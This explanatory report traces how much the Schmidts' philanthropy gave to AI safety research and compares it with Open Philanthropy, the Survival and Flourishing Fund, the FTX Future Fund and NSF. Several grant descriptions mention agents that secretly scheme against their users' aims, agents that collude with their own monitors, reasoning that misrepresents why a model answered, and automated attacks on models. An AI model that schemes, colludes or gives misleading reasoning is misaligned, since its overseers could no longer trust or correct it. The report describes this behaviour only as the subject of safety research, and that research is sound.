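*CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science Program* (Adams, 2025) describes two of the projects, both at the University of Illinois. Kang planned to measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Because agents act as well as answer questions, a realistic test has to give the agent a computer system to break into and record whether it succeeds. Developers and governments could use a series of such tests to detect when a new model crosses a dangerous threshold.

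Li planned a virtual environment in which software automatically attacks AI models and agents to find their weaknesses. The project would also examine how much access testers need. An outsider can usually only send requests to a model and read its replies, while the developer can inspect the model's internal workings. If outsiders can find the same faults without special access, independent testing will be fairly easy to arrange. Otherwise it will depend on companies granting that access.

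Adams was writing a month after the announcement, when neither project had results to report.

A further call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences' *AI Safety Science* offered up to $500,000 per project, over 12 to 18 months, for research on "inference-time compute", the computing a model does while answering a question rather than during training. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives researchers something to inspect but also creates new ways for a model to go wrong.

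Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington later received a $300,000 grant to study whether language models engage in motivated reasoning, as people do when they argue towards a conclusion they already favour. If a model does this, its written reasoning could be a poor guide to why it gave an answer. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) calls the grant a 2025 "Science of Trustworthy AI" award, using Schmidt Sciences' current name for its safety programme.

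### The 2026 calls

The 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call allowed much larger awards. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for projects lasting one to three years in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million. A notice on an effective altruism website, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, lists the upper tier as "$1M–$5M+", so $5 million may not have been a strict limit. A $5 million award would equal half of the programme's first round.

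The subject of *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* had also moved closer to alignment. The first of its three aims was to explain and predict misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. The request sought research on why safety-trained models can still learn goals that fail when conditions change.

The second aim was to develop measurements and remedies that also work on models and situations outside the original study. The third was to find ways for people to oversee AI more capable than themselves, and to deal with risks from many AI systems acting together. In its first round, the programme had asked mainly for better tests of existing language models.

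Applications closed on 17 May 2026, and Schmidt Sciences expected to announce its decisions that summer. No list of winners has been found, so it is unclear how much Schmidt Sciences awarded or whether any project received the maximum.

Schmidt Sciences also ran a joint funding call on the safety of large groups of interacting AI agents. According to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, the other funders were Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Projects could receive up to $1 million each, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with applications due by 8 August and decisions due in the autumn. Any awards would combine several funders' money, so the call's total would overstate the Schmidts' share.

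### Pledges and payments compared

AI2050 doesn't change the overall balance. By the end of 2024 it had announced $28.5 million in awards with published amounts. If a quarter of that went to safety, roughly the share of senior fellows' projects that qualified, safety funding would rise by about $7 million. That would still be much less than the $50 million for AI in science, and AI2050 also funded scientific applications.

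The payments below are minimums, and the amounts for 2022 to 2024 come from databases, not directly from the returns.

| Programme or recipient | Field | Pledged or announced | Traceable payments up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Science fellowship | AI for science | $148 million (2022) | $19.6 million |
| FutureHouse | AI for science | No figure found | $19.2 million |
| M²LINES | AI for science | No figure found | $8.2 million |
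| Other AI-for-science grants | AI for science | No figure found | $3.6 million |
| Convergent Research | Science, partly with AI | No figure found | $32 million in cash grants |
| Kyutai | General AI research | No figure found | $21.4 million |
| AI2050 | Mixed, including safety | $125 million (2022) | $558,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | AI safety | No figure found | $1 million |
| AI Safety Science, first round | AI safety | $10 million (2025) | None found |
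| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 call | AI safety | Up to $5 million or more per award | None; after 2024 |
| Joint call on groups of AI agents | AI safety | Up to $1 million per award, from several funders | None; after 2024 |

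## How did this money fit among the other funders of AI safety?

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, spent more on it in 2024 alone than AI2050 had announced in total awards since 2022. The Schmidts rank second if all of AI2050 counts as safety funding, but do not rank if only grants labelled as safety count.

### The other main funders

Open Philanthropy, which later renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving. It has funded AI safety since 2015. By about mid-2025 it had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

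At least three figures exist for Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending on AI safety. The chief executive's annual review, Berger (2025), *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gives roughly $50 million for technical safety research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey based largely on public grant databases, gives $63.6 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published by Coefficient Giving, gives $168 million, but that includes security and field-building (training, events and career support that bring people into the field). It also counts commitments, which may not all have been paid that year. By this wider measure, the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

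Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF distributed about $5.4 million for all causes in its two 2020 rounds, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The survey estimates that SFF spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022, $30 million in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024. The 2024 spending was part of a round totaling $19.86 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

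Tallinn's personal total is larger because it isn't limited to that round. His donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. That was the last year of a five-year pledge tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he had pledged 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million. Tallinn publishes his results each year, so outsiders can compare them with his pledge, which they can't do for AI2050.

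Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange financed the FTX Future Fund from February 2022 until the exchange went bankrupt that November. By August 2022, the fund had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million, according to the survey. Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived or that they had to return. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, according to Berger (2024), *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, and helped some of the affected organisations.

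The US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $20 million to AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. It sought ways to monitor AI systems in unfamiliar conditions and to work out their internal logic. Universities and nonprofits outside academia could apply. Of these funders' programmes, NSF's most resembles what the Schmidts later did.

### Where the Schmidts rank

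The table uses the survey's figures except for Open Philanthropy's total and the Schmidt rows. The second Schmidt row assumes that between a fifth and a quarter of AI2050's money went to safety, the same share as the senior fellows' projects that qualified as safety work. The AI2050 rows show announced awards, not payments.

| Funder | Period of total | Total for AI safety | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
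| Open Philanthropy | 2015 to mid-2025 | Over $450 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | From 2019, probably to 2023 | About $53 million | $13.2 million |
| FTX Future Fund | February to August 2022 | About $32 million | Closed |
| National Science Foundation | 2023 and 2024 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Schmidts: all of AI2050 | 2022 to 2024 | $28.5 million | $17.5 million |
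| Schmidts: AI2050 safety projects | 2022 to 2024 | $6 million to $7 million | $3.5 million to $4.4 million |
| Schmidts: grants labelled as safety | 2021 to 2024 | $1 million | None found |

If all of AI2050 is counted, the Schmidts rank second in 2024, ahead of SFF. If only its safety projects are counted, they fall to sixth or seventh. They are then also behind a $9.9 million OpenAI grant programme and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and roughly level with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

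Over the whole period, AI2050 ranks fourth among AI safety funders, just behind the FTX Future Fund. It would rank third if its first five senior fellows, whose award amounts are unpublished, received about $1 million each. Counting the full $125 million pledge would put the Schmidts second by a wide margin, but much of that money was for later years and for work unrelated to safety.

The Schmidts' share of AI safety funding is even less certain than their rank. The survey counts $111.2 million of safety funding in 2024 and does not list the Schmidts separately, so their safety projects would add 3% or 4% to that total. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much larger field. It estimates that climate philanthropy was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That would put AI safety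 and security philanthropy at $450 million to $750 million and the Schmidts' share below 1%.

The Schmidts' spending labelled as AI safety grew after 2024, but so did other donors'. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, lists $10 million from Schmidt Sciences for 2025 and a guess of $20 million for 2026. The 2026 estimates are $1 billion for Coefficient Giving and $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

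### What each funder paid for

Schmidt's money for AI safety went mostly to university researchers, through fellowships or calls for proposals on a set subject. The other private funders supported universities too, but they also paid for organisations that train researchers, campaign for laws or work outside academia.

AI2050 had no equivalent to some of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.7 million for one round of SERI MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors. It also gave $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, for "AI Safety Policy Advocacy", and $388,890 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk.

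Tallinn's money went to groups even further removed from universities. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and at least $1.5 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. A year later it recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The list also includes a few university laboratories, such as one at Cornell with $170,000. Most entries are for "general support", which an organisation can spend on whatever it needs.

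These choices follow from different ideas of the problem. The survey defines AI safety as work to reduce risks from advanced AI, including risks to human survival, and leaves out fairness, privacy and jobs. AI2050's question about how AI could turn out well by 2050 covers all of these. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development and off-switches, while the Schmidts' wider AI portfolio is more about beneficial AI and faster progress in capabilities.

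Award size doesn't explain the difference. Open Philanthropy's median safety grant was about $257,000, close to the $300,000 maximum for an early-career AI2050 fellow in the first two rounds. SFF's median was $100,000. But Open Philanthropy's average was $1.67 million, because it also made very large grants to whole organisations.

### Recipients in common

The two groups of donors sometimes funded the same people. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, gave Jacob Steinhardt $100,000 for alignment research in November 2022, according to an older version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The Schmidts' AI2050 program later made him a fellow.

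The same month, Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI2050 fellow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also supported the centre.

In 2023, Tallinn gave $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems can work together safely. It was his largest gift of the year, according to a reader's list under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024). In 2026, the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences in the call for research on large groups of AI agents.

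In its 2026 round, SFF named Convergent Research, the Schmidt Fund's former subsidiary, as the receiving charity for about $5.8 million from the AI safety donors Tallinn and Moskovitz. The money was intended for two projects, Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies.

Overlap in the institutions funded is easier to find, but less significant. Schmidt Sciences funded two projects at Ohio State University, awarding $500,000 to Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin for AI safety and $92,364 to Sachin Kumar for work on the safety of language models, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from TDAI, the university's data institute. Coefficient Giving has awarded Ohio State faculty more than $800,000, for subjects including how AI agents might collude with the systems meant to monitor them. The recap doesn't name those faculty, who may not be the researchers Schmidt Sciences funded.

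### The AI Safety Fund

The Schmidts also gave through pooled funds, to which several donors contribute and someone else chooses the grantees. The first was the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in October 2023. Its money came from the forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropic donors (the Schmidts, Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation). They gave over $10 million in total, so the Schmidt Fund's $1 million payment in 2023 was less than a tenth.

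The fund was meant to pay for independent tests of the most advanced AI models, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the forum, an association founded by four companies that make such models, took over management. The philanthropic donors' money may have reduced the fund's dependence on those companies, but the forum hasn't published a breakdown of contributions.

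Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients in the second round, who shared more than $5 million. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals. Four are universities (the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto), and the others are nonprofits and companies. This mix is very different from AI2050's.

Apollo Research, for instance, planned monitors to detect "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues aims its users didn't give it. The monitors are "black box", meaning they use only the agent's visible behaviour and don't examine the network inside. SecureBio proposed tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. Morgan State planned to compare people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, which would show how much the tools add to what people can already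 do.

Apollo, SecureBio and the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, which all received grants in this round, also appear in SFF's lists. FutureHouse, already one of the Schmidt Fund's larger grantees, won a grant to develop benchmarks for AI-designed experiments. The Illinois grant was for measuring the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can use computers, nearly the same subject as Daniel Kang's Schmidt Sciences project at that university. The forum doesn't name the researcher, so the grant may or may not have gone to Kang's group.

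### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences joined a larger funding pool, the Alignment Project, which was led by the UK government's AI Security Institute and started with over £15 million. Schmidt Sciences (2025) said the project planned to direct up to $20 million to safety research, with grants of up to $1.3 million each and access to computing. The project's other early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Britain and Canada.

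OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million increase. The partners haven't said how much Schmidt Sciences gave, so a total for Schmidt's funding can't safely include any of the £27 million.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. Three examples in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* show how far the organisers looked beyond the usual safety laboratories.

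The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember. Developers can make a system forget, which they can't do with a human employee, and they might use this to shape its behaviour.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network during training. Training runs can end in different solutions, and developers can't easily predict which. They will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that perform well but have the wrong aims.

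The third example, LawZero, has closer ties to the Schmidts. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and training discourages the checker from pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, who founded LawZero, had already received money from Schmidt Sciences and sat on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as did Zico Kolter, another Schmidt grantee. According to the institute, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the advisers' part in the selection is unclear, but a few people both received grants and advised a funder.

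### Did the money widen the field?

One view is that the Schmidts' money brought safety research into universities that the usual donors hadn't reached. Another is that it mostly supported established academics and that the Schmidts started funding safety late. Published arguments on these points are mainly about safety funding in general, so applying them to the Schmidts requires some care.

The best support for the first view comes from Coefficient Giving, the dominant donor, which argued in 2025 that it provided a large share of safety philanthropy and that other funders could correct its blind spots. Many of its grantees also want no single donor to provide most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another from Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger had called for a broader range of funders in 2024, after critics suggested that Open Philanthropy had too much influence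 over the debate on AI risk.

Money for academic research could also matter because universities may contribute a lot to AI safety. The funding survey cites an estimate that they contribute about as much as the donors and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The estimate discounts academic work heavily because much of it, such as research on robustness, has only an indirect bearing on advanced AI, but universities are so large that the remainder is still substantial. However, the estimate also weakens the case that the Schmidts' money mattered, since it suggests that universities were doing plenty of related work without it.

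The second view is persuasive on timing. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy, after nearly a decade in the field, had been too slow to spend on technical safety research, and he blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier results. If the Schmidts' own safety programme had made its first grants in 2023 instead of 2025, it would have filled a gap that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, now regrets leaving. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller pool of donors founded in 2023, filled part of that gap, and Coefficient Giving has said it was glad of the help.

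The claim about established academics is only partly right. It fits AI2050's senior fellows, whom the program chose for their prominence, such as Stuart Russell and Yejin Choi. It fits the more numerous early-career fellows less well, though too few of their projects are publicly described to show how many brought new people into safety. Steinhardt, the clearest case among them, was already working on alignment with Open Philanthropy's money.

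The grant records for 2019 to 2024 favour the second view. The first becomes more plausible in 2025, when Schmidt Sciences funded both Bengio and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, and the Alignment Project, which Schmidt Sciences supported, began paying economists and physicists to work on alignment. But grants show only who was paid, so to find out whether the money widened the field, someone would have to compare the winners' later work with that of the several hundred applicants the Alignment Project turned down.
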